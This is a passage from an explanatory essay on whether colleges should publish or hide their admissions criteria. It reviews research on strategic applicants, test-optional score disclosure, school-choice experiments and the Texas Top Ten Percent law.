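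The data also included the social connections between Prosper's users, so the researchers could simulate what each person would learn from friends and friends of friends. In the simulation, one woman misjudged the rule because nearly all her contacts had failed to get a loan. She changed her record and lost a loan she would otherwise have got. Another user could have qualified with a small change but knew too few people to realise it. Roughly half of the qualified people who would have succeeded under a public rule failed when they had very little information.

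A selective college has some protection against these errors. It has places to fill, so if many good applicants stopped at 78, it would lower its cutoff and admit most of them. In Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues also found that their gaming-aware rules made smaller errors when secret than when public. Those rules paid people according to their rating, without a cutoff, so a participant who fell slightly short lost a few shillings rather than the whole payment. Hiding the weights is likely to do the most harm where a small shortfall changes the whole decision.

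Publishing a rule can also make it more accurate by changing what the decision-maker rewards. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) models a firm that uses an algorithm to choose among people who respond to it. In the model, the firm gains from disclosing the algorithm under a broad set of conditions, and its predictions improve under some conditions.

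Suppose the college in the earlier example, which rewards long lists of activities, has kept its rule secret. If it publishes the rule, everyone pads their list, and the college has to shift the weight to something harder to fake, such as an advanced mathematics course. If the course takes much less effort for well-prepared students, they will take it and others won't, and the course may separate the two groups better than the lists did. The well-prepared students may still prefer secrecy, since they now have to take a demanding course for a place they would have got anyway. Wang and colleagues likewise find that disclosure does not always benefit the people the algorithm scores.

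Hidden rules cause another problem when they change. Universities in some countries publish the cutoffs from past years, and applicants may prepare as if those cutoffs still applied. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model a decision-maker who starts without knowing the best rule and revises the current one after each mistake. Applicants in the model cannot see the current rule, so they respond to an average of past rules, with recent ones counting for more.

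Suppose each rule counts for 0.8 times as much as the one that followed it, and the decision-maker has already used many rules. A new rule then makes up a fifth of the average after one round and more than half only after four. In the meantime, the decision-maker cannot easily tell whether the new rule is bad or applicants are still responding to the old one. Shao and colleagues prove that secrecy can multiply the number of mistakes by about 1 / (1 − 0.8), or 5, in the worst case. In other cases, the multiplier is the number of starting records that people can turn into the same final record.

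These are worst-case limits, not forecasts. The model also assumes that some rule would judge everyone correctly, so a decision-maker who found that rule and kept it would make no further mistakes once applicants had adjusted to it. For a college, the result is mainly a warning against changing a secret formula often.

### Deciding whether to submit a test score

American applicants have recently faced a simpler hidden rule under test-optional policies. They choose whether to submit a test score, and most colleges don't explain exactly how they judge an application without one. Unlike a hidden weight, this rule affects what applicants reveal after taking the test, so their choices are evidence of how well they can reason about a secret rule, but not of how such a rule affects their studying.

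In theory, all applicants except those with the lowest possible score should submit their scores. Suppose a college assumes that each applicant who withholds a score has the average score of everyone who withholds. Applicants above that average gain by submitting. When they submit, the average among the rest falls, so those above the new average gain by submitting too. This repeats until only applicants with the lowest possible score are left.

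In *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores*, McManus, Howell and Hurwitz (2023) examined what applicants did when the pandemic led most selective colleges to adopt test-optional policies. They studied 275,920 US applicants who had taken the SAT and sent 503,247 applications to 50 colleges for entry in autumn 2021. Howell and Hurwitz work for the College Board, which has an interest in the SAT's reputation, but the partnership also gave the researchers unusually good data, because they could see the scores that applicants had withheld from colleges.

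Only 44 percent of the applications included a score. After adjusting for other differences, McManus and colleagues found that applicants submitted scores near the bottom of a college's usual range less than half the time and scores in the top fifth about 90 percent of the time. Applicants became more likely to submit a score than to withhold it at around the 25th percentile of the college's enrolled students, a figure many colleges publish. Students who applied to several colleges often sent a score to one where it was relatively high and withheld the same score from another where it was relatively low.

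Applicants also seem to have considered what a college would assume about a missing score. A college will probably expect a student with excellent grades to have a good score, so such a student has more to gain from withholding a mediocre one. At the 25th percentile, students with grades around B or B-minus submitted their scores about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for students with A or A-plus grades.

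The wording of a policy made a difference too. McManus and colleagues sorted colleges by how important their websites made scores sound. At colleges that stressed the value of scores, applicants at or above the 40th percentile submitted them more than 90 percent of the time. At colleges that played scores down, even applicants above the median submitted them only about 60 percent of the time. The colleges also differed in how selective they were, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

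Applicants did not trust the colleges completely. Those with low scores were more likely to withhold them if they lived where the pandemic had closed many test centres. In those areas, a missing score looked less suspicious. But most colleges appear to have kept their promise not to penalise applicants without scores:

| Applicants' scores compared with the college's other applicants | Colleges where those who withheld were likelier to get in | Colleges where those who submitted were likelier to get in |
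|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 56% | 14% |
| Highest quarter | 18% | 58% |

The table counts differences of at least 3 percentage points. It compares admission rates without adjusting for grades or anything else, so some of the differences may reflect who chose to submit scores.

Richer applicants had no obvious advantage in deciding whether to submit a score. Applicants with no parent who had finished college included a score in about a third of their applications, compared with 48 percent for others. But the difference nearly disappeared when McManus and colleagues compared applicants whose scores were equally high by a college's standards. Applicants from poorer neighbourhoods were somewhat more likely to submit low scores. These results count against the 8.8-point case, in which only Cara understands the rule. However, deciding whether a score is high enough to send is much easier than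 guessing a weight, because colleges publish their students' scores.

Applicants who behave similarly can still get unequal results if a college considers each applicant's school and background when it reads scores. Suppose a college's published range starts at 1450 and Lena, whose school rarely sends anyone there, scores 1400. A student from a well-known private school would be right to withhold that score. But the college would be impressed that Lena reached 1400 at her school, so she might be wrong to withhold hers, and she couldn't learn this from the published range.

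In *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) found that high-achieving applicants to Dartmouth College from less advantaged backgrounds submitted their scores too rarely. Their chance of admission was 2.9 percent if they withheld a score and 10.2 percent if they reported it. High achievers who would be the first in their family to attend college were 2.4 times as likely to be admitted if they reported a score. Applicants chose whether to report, so those who did may also have had other strengths. Even so, a difference this large suggests that many less advantaged applicants withheld scores that would have helped them.

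More disclosure would probably have helped these applicants, but knowing the weight on the test would not have been enough, because they needed to know how Dartmouth adjusted a score for an applicant's background. A college that published only w could still hide the most useful part of its rule.

Other disadvantaged applicants may have gained when tests became optional. Avery, Shi and Magouirk (2025), in *Test-Optional College Admissions*, found that elite colleges enrolled more students with high grades and lower scores, particularly first-generation and lower-income students. But underrepresented students did not apply to these colleges at higher rates. The EDU Ledger's *Test-Optional Policies Failed to Boost Underrepresented Student Applications to Elite Colleges* adds that most applicants to the most selective colleges still submitted scores. The policy let students apply without a good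 score, but it also left them to guess how colleges would interpret a missing one. Enrolment figures cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

### Guessing how a college treats a missing score

Chen and Jin (2025), in *Voluntary Report of Standardized Test Scores*, used a laboratory experiment to isolate the effect of guessing. Each participant played an applicant for 50 rounds. In every round, the computer gave her a private number from 1 to 5, which stood for her test score, and a public number from 1 to 5, which stood for grades, background and everything else a college can see. The two numbers tended to be high or low together. She chose whether to report the private number, and a simulated college admitted the half of the applicants with the highest totals. If she didn't report it, the college filled in a number using a rule she didn't know.

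Participants saw whether they were admitted and the range of private numbers that admitted applicants had reported. In the stricter version, the college filled in missing numbers with half of the 25th percentile of that range. Participants reported a 1 about 22 percent of the time and a 5 about 94 percent of the time. As in McManus and colleagues' data, among people with the same score, those who looked better on paper were less likely to report it. Among people with a private number of 3, those with the lowest public number reported it 90 percent of the time, and those with the highest reported it 21 percent of the time. Across all private numbers, people with the highest public number still reported more often, because their private numbers tended to be high too.

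The participants learned about the hidden rule from round to round, but imperfectly. Chen and Jin used the participants' behaviour to simulate 16 policies that made reporting optional and treated a missing score in different ways. They measured the class's preparation by its average private number and its diversity by how much its public numbers varied. Requiring everyone to report gave better results on both measures than 11 of the 16 optional policies, and ignoring the private number altogether gave the worst results on both.

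A few test-optional policies produced a more diverse but less prepared class than a test requirement did, because they treated missing scores harshly without saying so. Some applicants with high public numbers underestimated the penalty and withheld their scores, which left more places for applicants with low public numbers who had reported theirs. This resembles the last row of the table for Cara and Hana, where secrecy helps Hana because Cara guesses badly. When Chen and Jin simulated applicants who knew the rule, the diversity advantage disappeared.

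A college could not rely on this effect for long. Parents, high schools and paid advisers have strong reasons to discover a hidden penalty, and Chen and Jin expect them to pass on what they learn from one year's applicants to the next year's. Applicants with good advisers would probably stop making the mistake first. Most test-optional colleges also tell applicants that withholding a score will not hurt them, and the policy would contradict that.

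### Hiding an applicant's place in the queue

Some admissions systems publish their rules but don't tell applicants where they stand. New York City, for example, breaks ties for school places with lottery numbers, which it kept from families until 2022. Applicants in such a system may not know which schools are worth researching. Uncertainty about their chances can also deter people from applying at all, which matters for the Texas percent plan.

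*Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (Artemov and Pan, 2026) tested the effect of this kind of secrecy on 180 people in a laboratory in Melbourne. Three students choose in turn between two schools. School A has one place, worth 30 Australian dollars. School B has room for everyone, and its value is drawn separately for each student, with an equal chance of 40 dollars or 10. Before choosing, a student can pay to find out B's value to her.

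A student who doesn't pay will want A, because B is worth only 25 dollars on average. Paying is most useful to the student who chooses first. Half the time, she discovers that B is worth 40 dollars and takes it instead of A, gaining 10 dollars, so the information is worth 5 dollars to her. If the first student pays, the second has a one in two chance of finding A free, so the information is worth half as much to her, or 2.50 dollars. If the first student doesn't pay, she takes A, and the second has no choice to make.

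In theory, this gives the designer a reason to be vague about students' positions. Suppose the information costs 3 dollars and is worth 5 dollars to the first student and 2.50 to the second. If students know their exact position, only the first will pay. If two students know only that they are first or second, and each expects the other to pay, the information is worth 3.75 dollars on average to each of them. Both pay, more students end up at the school that suits them, and the total payoff rises.

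The participants did not behave this way. Artemov and Pan asked them how much they would pay for the information in different situations, then calculated the total payoff for 27 combinations of costs. Theory predicted that partial knowledge of positions would do at least as well as full knowledge in every case. In the laboratory, full knowledge gave the highest payoffs, followed by partial knowledge and then none.

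The likely reason is that uncertainty made the game harder to understand. The information is worth more to a student when those ahead of her also buy it, because A is then more likely to be free. Among participants who knew their exact position, 40 percent responded in line with this logic, compared with 33 percent of those with partial knowledge and 19 percent of those with none. In the last group, 22 percent responded in the opposite direction. Participants also played with robots whose choices they knew, to check that the results weren't due to participants expecting the wrong behaviour from each other. The ranking of the three policies stayed the same.

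Unlike college applicants, participants in the experiment could not improve their position through effort, so disclosing the rule could not lead to the gaming that critics fear. The relevant finding is that a policy of vagueness can look good in a model because the model assumes that people handle uncertainty well. Several arguments for hiding weights, including Avasarala and colleagues' case for partial disclosure to cautious applicants, rest on a similar assumption.

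Payoffs fell short of the theoretical level under all three policies. Participants made poor choices even when the researchers told them their exact chance of finding A free. About 17 percent were willing to pay to learn the value of B even if that chance was zero and the answer could not affect where they went.

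## Texas: a published guarantee of admission

In 1997 Texas passed a law guaranteeing students near the top of their high school class a place at any public university in the state. The University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin) judged all other applicants by weights that it kept secret. Economists have since estimated how many students applied because of the guarantee, and looked for families who changed schools or homes to qualify for it.

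### The Top Ten Percent law

In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled in *Hopwood v. Texas* that the University of Texas law school could not consider race in admissions, and all of the state's public universities stopped doing so the next year. *Jockeying for Position*, by Cullen, Long and Reback, reports that black, Hispanic and Native American students made up a fifth of enrolment at each of the state's two flagship universities in 1995, but 16 percent at UT Austin and 13 percent at Texas A&M by 1997.

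Governor George W. Bush signed the Top Ten Percent law in May 1997, and it first applied to students entering college in 1998. Because many Texas high schools were heavily Hispanic or heavily black, a rule that took the same share of students from every school could admit more minority students without mentioning race.

The law required high schools to rank their students and tell the top quarter where they stood. The guarantee depended on the latest rank available at the application deadline, usually from the end of eleventh grade or the middle of twelfth. When students chose where to apply, they therefore knew whether they had the guarantee. In slides for *Ranking Up by Moving Out*, Cortes and Friedson (2010) reproduce a letter from the governor's office, dated October 1999, that congratulates its recipient on being in the top 10 percent. The law let each high school decide how to calculate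 rank.

UT Austin judged everyone else by the academic and personal indices described earlier, so those applicants could not calculate their own scores.

### The threshold today

By 2009, automatic admissions filled 81 percent of UT Austin's entering class. The legislature then allowed the university to limit them to 75 percent of the places for Texas residents and to adjust the threshold each year. Other public universities in Texas still guarantee admission to the top 10 percent.

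UT Austin has tightened its threshold as applications have grown. UT News (2017) reported a cut from 7 to 6 percent after applications rose from 38,000 in 2013 to more than 51,000 in 2017. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported the next cut, to 5 percent. UT Austin's *Review & Decision Process* lists the 5 percent threshold for students entering in 2026 and 2027, and the Texas Education Agency's *The University of Texas at Austin Automatic Admission Policy* (2025) confirms it for 2027.

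UT News' *UT Sets Academic Performance Records, Remains the No. 1 Public University* (2026) reports 98,841 applications for the latest entering class of 9,487. State law reserves 90 percent of first-year places for Texans (UT News, 2021). If Texans filled exactly that share and automatic admissions filled three quarters of those places, about 6,400 students were admitted on class rank alone and about 3,100 through holistic review.

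Each autumn, the university tells high schools what rank their current eleventh-graders must reach by the end of that school year. By the time of the announcement, these students have already earned most of the grades that determine their rank. A ninth-grader who aims for the top 6 percent may find two years later that she needs to be in the top 5 percent.

### Who applied because of the guarantee

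The guarantee seems to have added little for top students who would have applied to the state's flagships, UT Austin and Texas A&M, anyway, because nearly all of them already got in. Cullen and colleagues calculate that from 1992 to 1997, UT Austin rejected only 3 percent of Texan applicants from the top tenth of their class and Texas A&M rejected 2 percent, for a total of about 225 rejections a year. But many top students never applied. Even in 2002, with the guarantee in place, only about 54 percent of the top tenth applied to a flagship.

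In a study published in *Econometrica* in November 2025, Kapor examines how much of the law's effect came from students who applied because of it. The detailed figures here come from his 2024 working paper, and the published abstract gives the same main results.

In spring 2002, when the guarantee covered the whole top tenth and neither flagship considered race, the Texas Higher Education Opportunity Project surveyed 13,803 seniors at 105 randomly chosen Texas public high schools. It interviewed 5,836 of them again a year later. Kapor uses the 4,143 who had taken the SAT or ACT. The survey recorded their test scores, which tenth of their class they were in, up to five college applications, and the colleges' replies. Records from the flagships add exact class ranks, college grades and majors.

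Students just inside and just outside the top tenth are similar, but only those inside have the guarantee. In the survey, the share of students applying to a flagship jumps by about 18 percentage points between the second tenth and the top tenth. Some of that jump would exist without the guarantee, because better students apply more often. Kapor estimates that removing the guarantee, with all else unchanged, would cut the top tenth's application rate by 13.7 points. He cites estimates of 11 to 13.6 points from Daugherty, Martorell and McFarlin's study of one urban school district.

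### Separating better odds from better information

Kapor then models what applicants know. A college's rating of an applicant has two main parts. One is a weighted sum of things the applicant can see, chiefly her test score, class rank, how her score compares with her school's average, and her school's poverty rate. The other, which Kapor calls "caliber", covers her essays, her background and everything else in the file. The applicant has only a rough idea of her own caliber. She applies if the chance of a place is worth the effort, and each college admits the applicants it rates highest until it is full.

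Kapor estimated the secret weights from the survey. At a school with average scores, moving up a tenth of the class in class rank added about as much to an applicant's rating as scoring 90 to 100 points higher on the SAT.

He uses two patterns to work out how much applicants knew. The first is whether students with very high test scores apply more often when they have the guarantee. These students were almost certain to get in even from just outside the top tenth, so if they do apply more often, they must have been unsure of their chances without it. The second is whether, among students who look alike on paper, those who also apply to a highly selective private college get into UT Austin more often than those who also apply to a regional campus. If so, the more ambitious applicants probably knew something good about their own files.

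Students from poor schools knew the least about their chances of admission. Without the guarantee, the average student in the top tenth of the class would have had about a 90 percent chance of getting into UT Austin from the most affluent schools and about a 65 percent chance from the poorest. Students at the poorest schools whose true chance would have been 95 percent believed, on average, that it was below 70 percent. Applying was no more burdensome for students from poor schools than for others, so uncertainty about admission set them apart.

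Suppose Maya attends one of these schools. A place at UT Austin is worth $1,000 more to her than her next choice, and applying costs her $800 in fees, time and trouble. Her true chance of admission is 95 percent, so an application is worth $950 and she ought to apply. But she thinks her chance is 70 percent, which makes an application worth only $700 to her, so she doesn't. The guarantee raises her true chance by only 5 percentage points, but it raises her estimate by 30, so she now values an application at the full $1,000 and applies.

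Kapor then simulates 2002 without the law and adds its effects one at a time:

1. The flagships admit every top-tenth student who would have applied anyway. This raises the share of the top tenth attending a flagship from 24.7 to 27.5 percent.
2. Top-tenth students learn of the guarantee and reconsider where to apply. The share rises by another 6.3 points, to 33.9 percent.
3. The flagships run short of places and raise their cutoffs for everyone else.

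The first two steps add up to 9.1 points. The second, which Kapor calls the effect of information, accounts for 69 percent of that.

"Information" here covers every place gained because a top-tenth student changed her applications, so the second step includes a student who correctly judged her chance at 40 percent and applied once it became 100 percent. Applicants' beliefs in the model are also right on average, so students like Maya are balanced by others who put their chances at 70 percent but have weaker files than they realise. The two-thirds figure therefore measures how students respond to a promise they can rely on. A college that published its weights without promising admission would encourage some applicants and discourage others.

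The model may also overstate the response somewhat. It predicts that applications jump by about 24 points at the edge of the top tenth, compared with 18 in the survey, mostly because it overestimates the jump at Texas A&M. The two figures nearly match for UT Austin.

### How the new students did

The students the guarantee drew in had college grade averages 0.71 points higher than those of the students they displaced. They were also 16 percentage points more likely to stay for two years, and 10 points more likely both to stay and to major in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The last figure may be too high because the model leaves out UT Austin's separate selective admissions process for engineering.

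The admissions offices would nonetheless have preferred the displaced students. By the colleges' own ratings, the gap between each student drawn in and the one displaced was about equal to a difference of 2.3 tenths in class rank. Kapor found a likely reason, which is that among students with the same test scores, class rank and type of school, those with higher caliber earned lower grades at both flagships. Admissions offices may have good reasons to value qualities that don't raise grades, but this result doesn't support defending secret weights as a way to find the best-prepared students.

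Students from the poorest quarter of high schools gained most. Without the law, 6.6 percent of those who had taken an entrance exam would have attended a flagship. Better odds of admission raised that share by about 12 percent of its starting level, and new applications raised it by another 29 percent. Higher cutoffs for students outside the top tenth then reversed about a third of the total gain. The cutoffs reversed more of the gain for black and Hispanic students, and Kapor concludes that the law did not provide meaningful affirmative action.

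Kapor also simulated telling all students about financial aid. Without the guarantee, this did not help students in the top tenth, because more students of every rank applied and the cutoffs rose. With the guarantee, students in the top tenth knew they would get in, and the information raised their attendance at a flagship slightly, from 33.9 to 34.3 percent.

### Publishing the weights the college already used

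The Texas law made part of the admissions rule public and also replaced the colleges' usual weights with class rank alone. To separate these changes, Kapor simulates a guarantee based on the flagships' existing weights. In the simulation, the flagships add up the visible part of each student's rating as before and promise admission to everyone above a certain total, regardless of caliber. Everyone else goes through the usual review.

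| Guarantee | Attendance without it | Added by better odds | Added by new applications | Grade advantage over displaced students | Change in the colleges' own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by class rank (the Texas law) | 24.7% | 2.8 points | 6.3 points | 0.71 | −0.56 |
| Top 5% by existing weights | 42.8% | 1.9 points | 3.2 points | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Top 10% by existing weights | 39.4% | 2.4 points | 4.4 points | 0.38 | 0.00 |
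| Top 20% by existing weights | 34.7% | 2.9 points | 5.7 points | 0.68 | −0.13 |

The first three columns of numbers cover students with the guarantee, and the last two compare the students drawn in with those displaced. New applications again account for about two thirds of the increase. The students drawn in again earn better grades, so the academic gains do not depend on using class rank.

A guarantee of this kind causes little loss by the colleges' own standards, because they would rarely have rejected students with such high totals. But the estimates of that loss are imprecise, because the standard errors for the top 5 and 10 percent are larger than the loss under the Texas law.

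Students from poor high schools do not gain from this version. A few more of them get in at first, but rising cutoffs cancel the increase. They gained under the Texas law because every school had a top tenth, however low its test scores. A college that published its existing weights with a guarantee might therefore attract stronger students without drawing them from a wider range of schools.

Kapor assumes that a college acting alone can't make such a promise credible, because it would be tempted to break it once the applications arrived. The Texas law removed that temptation. Frankel and Kartik described the same temptation for a college that announces a low weight on the test.

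### What happened to the students who lost places

The flagships had limited room, so each student the guarantee drew in displaced another. Black, Denning and Rothstein (2023), in *Winners and Losers?*, followed two groups of Texas students into college and work. The first group ranked highly at disadvantaged high schools and gained access under the law. More of these students enrolled in college and graduated, and there is some evidence that they earned more seven to nine years after college.

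The second group attended more advantaged high schools, ranked lower in their class, and tended to lose access. They went to less selective colleges, but Black and colleagues found no fall in their overall college enrolment, graduation or earnings. The law therefore seems to have helped the students who gained access more than it hurt those who lost it.

Kapor's results suggest why. Top-tenth students who missed a flagship were more likely to attend a two-year college or no college, while displaced students usually went to another public university. Those students displaced others in turn, but Kapor finds that more students overall stayed in college.

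In a study covering 18 years of the plan, however, Cortes found little or no effect on equity of access. High schools that had always sent many students to the flagships were still far better represented there than other schools. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kapor's result. Kapor compares the law with a simulated 2002 without it, and a share that starts at 6.6 percent can grow by a quarter and remain small.

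### Choosing a high school for its class rank

A guarantee based on class rank gives students a reason to attend a school with weaker classmates. Cullen and colleagues write the increase in a student's chance of admission as

τ × (1 − a)

where τ is her chance of reaching the top tenth at a given school and a is her chance of getting into a flagship by the ordinary route.

Suppose Noor has an 80 percent chance of being admitted without the guarantee. At a competitive magnet school, which takes students from across the district, she has a 20 percent chance of reaching the top tenth. The guarantee helps only in the 20 percent of cases where she would otherwise be rejected, so it adds 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percentage points, and raises her chance of admission to 84 percent. At her neighbourhood school she has a 70 percent chance of reaching the top tenth, so the guarantee adds 14 points and raises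 her chance to 94 percent. Before the law, her choice of school didn't affect her chance of admission. Now she has to weigh the neighbourhood school's 10-point advantage against what she would learn at the magnet school.

Cullen and colleagues followed six cohorts of eighth-graders, from 1992–93 to 1997–98, to the schools they attended in tenth grade. The first three cohorts chose those schools before the law and the last three after it. The researchers used eighth-grade test scores to estimate each student's chance of reaching the top tenth of the class at every nearby school. They kept each school's standard fixed at its level for the first cohort, so that changes in test results could not be mistaken for changes in school choice.

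They found that students who could improve their rank by choosing a different school did so slightly more often after the law. The main estimates cover students with above-average scores in 65 districts that had more than one high school. In the last cohort, 12,675 of these students had a real opportunity to improve their rank, meaning that their chance of reaching the top tenth differed by at least 20 points between nearby schools. About 1.1 percent of them, or just over 140 students, changed their choice because of the law. Among those likely to apply to a flagship, 5.2 percent did.

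In an earlier version, Cullen, Long and Reback (2011) gave a much higher figure, "as many as 25 percent". The difference probably comes from the comparison group, since the number who switched is about a quarter of the number who would have applied to a flagship and been rejected. But eighth-graders can't know whether a flagship will reject them four years later, so the later version treats 5 percent as the proper rate.

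The few students who responded went to schools where the standard for the top tenth was 19 percentile points lower on average and the poverty rate was 22 percentage points higher. Most did not move house. They typically stayed with their middle-school classmates at the neighbourhood school instead of going to a magnet school.

This is gaming as defined earlier, because a student's rank rises without any improvement in her preparation. It also worked slightly against the purpose of the law. About 20 percent of the white students who switched pushed a black or Hispanic student out of the top tenth. Minority students who switched did not, on average, displace any white students, because they too mostly moved to schools where the students just below them were minorities. Switching also brought stronger students into weaker schools, which might have helped their new classmates. So few students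 switched that both effects were negligible statewide.

Cullen and colleagues consider their estimates lower bounds. Parents know more about their children's prospects than is evident from eighth-grade scores, and some families will have chosen a district years earlier. Competition for the remaining places at UT Austin also grew after the study ended, which strengthened the incentive. In a separate survey of 2002 sophomores, 10 percent of those who changed high schools over the next two years said they did so to improve their class rank.

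### House prices near weaker schools

If families move to improve a child's rank, homes near weaker schools should become more valuable. Cortes and Friedson sorted Texas high schools into fifths by their ACT scores from before the law. They compared home values in the districts of the lowest fifth with those in the next fifth, from 1994–95 to 2005–06. After the law, home values in the lowest fifth's districts rose 4.9 percent relative to those in the next fifth's, or about $2,000 on an average home in 1990 dollars.

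Two checks support the link to the law. Cortes and Friedson found no similar rise when they compared the two highest fifths, where families had little to gain from the guarantee. They also found that the rise occurred only in counties with many high schools, where moving to another school's area was easiest.

However, this evidence is weaker than that on school choice. Cortes and Friedson had only three years of prices from before the law, and the two groups of districts were quite different. About 35 percent of the lowest-scoring schools were in large cities, compared with about 12 percent of those in the next fifth. Cullen and colleagues point out that changes in school funding and accountability around the same time could also have raised prices near weak schools.

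The method also can't show how many families moved, who they were, or whether prices rose in one group of districts or fell in the other. In the 2010 version, the number of homes near the weakest schools rose by 11.6 percent relative to the comparison group. The abstract of the published paper (Cortes and Friedson, 2014) includes the finding on prices but not the one on the number of homes.

The 140 students a year, most of whom did not move, seem too few to have raised house prices in the areas served by a fifth of the state's high schools. The two findings are compatible if many more families responded in later years or before their children reached eighth grade. Otherwise, something besides the law probably explains part of the price rise.

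### Comparing the benefit with the gaming

For a rough comparison, suppose that 20,000 top-tenth students in one year have taken the SAT or ACT. An increase of 9.1 percentage points then means about 1,800 more of them at the flagships, about 1,270 of them because of new applications. Just over 140 students in a cohort changed high schools because of the law. Even if the true number were five times as large, about 700, it would be well below the 1,270 attributed to new applications.

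However, the two counts measure different things. Each extra student at a flagship took a place from someone else, so 1,800 is not a net gain in places. A student who changes high school takes at most one guarantee from a classmate. The school-choice estimate also comes from the first years of the law and leaves out districts with a single high school.

Kapor's model cannot settle the comparison, because it takes each student's high school, grades and test scores as given and does not measure how the guarantee changed them. Kapor leaves out school choice on the grounds that few students moved, but says that a full assessment would also have to consider how the law affected students' learning before college.

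The missing effects could go either way. A student just below the threshold has a strong reason to study harder, while one safely above it gains nothing from a higher SAT score unless she wants a course such as engineering, which the guarantee did not cover. A school can't put more students in the top tenth by raising everyone's marks, so the law gives it less reason to inflate grades than Chile's formula did.

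Students can still protect their rank by choosing courses carefully. In Community Impact (2017), the owner of an Austin tutoring service said that many of her clients came to her to stay in the top 10 percent, and that electives such as band, art or choir could lower a student's grade average. She had also heard of students transferring to less rigorous schools. This is one person's account, but it describes effects that neither Kapor nor Cullen and colleagues measured. Their figures don't show whether students give up band to protect their averages or learn more chemistry to raise them.

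## Disclosing less than the full formula

A college that keeps its weights secret to prevent gaming may also do so because outsiders who don't know them can't ask why it rejected one applicant and took another with lower scores. A college sincerely worried about gaming has options between secrecy and publishing the full formula. It can publish a minimum or a range, consider scores only in bands, add an element of chance, or show the formula to auditors but not to applicants.

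### Secrecy that has nothing to do with gaming

In *Test-Optional Admissions*, Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2024) ask why a college would choose not to see test scores that it is free to ignore. They cite their own proof that, under broad conditions, a college that can use scores as it likes and commit to a rule never gains by making the test optional. The proof allows for test preparation that is more burdensome for some applicants than for others, but it leaves out applicants who find it prohibitively hard to take the test.

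Their answer is public pressure. Suppose scores in some group of applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the public thinks the college should admit those above 40. The public disagrees by 10 points if the college admits someone who scored 30, and by 30 points if it rejects someone who scored 70. When the college doesn't collect scores, the public can only judge these applicants by their average, which is 50.

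| What the college does with the whole group | Average disagreement if scores are visible | Average disagreement if scores are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Admits everyone | 8 | 0 |
| Rejects everyone | 18 | 10 |

The decisions in each row are the same, but hiding the scores reduces the criticism, even though the public in this model knows that applicants who withhold scores tend to have low ones.

A test-optional policy can help the college even more. Suppose the college wants only applicants who score above 60. If the test were compulsory and the college cared about public disagreement as much as about its own preferences, it would compromise on a cutoff of 50. Under a test-optional policy, it can announce that it will treat a missing score as a 60 and admit only applicants with higher scores. Applicants with 60 or less then withhold their scores, and because their average is 30, the public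 agrees that the college should reject them. Those who scored between 50 and 60 lose places they would have had under a compulsory test, and the public can't see that they met its standard.

The same method works for applicants whom the college favours. If it would take any alumni child who scores above 10, it can treat missing scores so generously that all of them withhold their scores and get in. Dessein and colleagues prove that when the college can choose freely how to treat missing scores, making the test optional helps applicants for whom the college is more lenient than the public and hurts those for whom it is stricter. The public never gains from the change, by its own standards. Stronger public pressure can backfire by leading a college to hide scores it would otherwise have used.

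In this model, the college gains from seeing less even though applicants cannot change their scores, which rules out gaming. The model concerns hidden scores rather than hidden weights, but publishing the weights would expose a college to similar criticism, because anyone could find rejected applicants with a higher index than admitted ones. The public disagrees with colleges about what should count. Dessein and colleagues cite a 2022 Pew survey in which 85 percent of respondents wanted test scores to be at least a minor factor in admissions, compared with 25 percent for family ties to the college.

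The model also assumes that the public judges each decision but never blames the college for choosing not to look at scores. Colleges that dropped the test did attract that criticism, and some have brought the test back. Dartmouth and Johns Hopkins cited their own data on the value of scores, which Dessein and colleagues interpret as a sign that these colleges' preferences had moved closer to the public's. A college with a private reason for secrecy could still be right to worry about gaming.

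### Testing the gaming claim

In their 2026 article, Cofone and Strandburg propose testing such claims by looking at a rule's mistakes. A rule can mistakenly accept unqualified applicants or reject qualified ones. Gaming adds mistakes of the first kind, while applicants who use the rule to correct errors about themselves remove mistakes of the second kind. The mistakes a rule already makes are therefore evidence of which response is more likely.

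A rule that makes few mistakes is usually hard to game, because what it measures is closely tied to what the decision-maker wants. The exception is when people can freely change the first without changing the second. In Cofone and Strandburg's example, entering a gang's hideout is an excellent sign of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves elsewhere. In admissions, a test that reuses old questions might be accurate only until applicants get hold of them.

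If a rule often accepts unqualified applicants and rejects qualified ones, there is little accuracy to protect, and an applicant who responds to it may well be qualified. The gaming argument is most plausible for rules of middling quality. Even then, Cofone and Strandburg want the decision-maker to explain why gaming is more likely than the correction of errors. They are also suspicious when a decision-maker who already tolerates accepting many unqualified applicants objects to gaming, because gaming produces the same kind of mistake.

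Differences between groups matter most in their test. Suppose a college uses a quick first screening to decide which files its readers will see, with these results:

| | Applicants from well-known schools | Applicants from little-known schools |
|---|---|---|
| Well prepared | 400 | 400 |
| Well prepared but screened out | 100 | 240 |
| Not well prepared | 600 | 600 |
| Not well prepared but passed to readers | 60 | 30 |

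Cofone and Strandburg discuss screening of this kind in hiring and college admissions. A college with more good applicants than places loses little by screening out some of them, while every weak file that gets through takes up a reader's time. Society also benefits from more efficient screening, so some imbalance is reasonable. But here the college wrongly screens out 60 percent of well-prepared applicants from little-known schools and 25 percent of those from well-known ones. Under their proposal, a gap like this creates a presumption in favour of more disclosure, which the college can rebut with a good explanation.

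In this example, the college has some reason to worry about gaming, because few weak applicants get in now and publication might let in more. But publication might also help many of the 240 well-prepared applicants from little-known schools whom the college turned away.

A real college would struggle to fill in the table because it doesn't know how the applicants it rejected would have done. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly, or checking past decisions against what happened later. If a decision-maker can't estimate its errors at all, they treat that as a warning and compare outcomes by group instead. The federal ACTS survey would collect such outcomes, but a gap in admission rates may reflect a gap in preparation rather than mistakes. The test is therefore more useful to identify where a college should explain its decisions than to check whether the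 explanation is true.

### Whether applicants are owed the criteria

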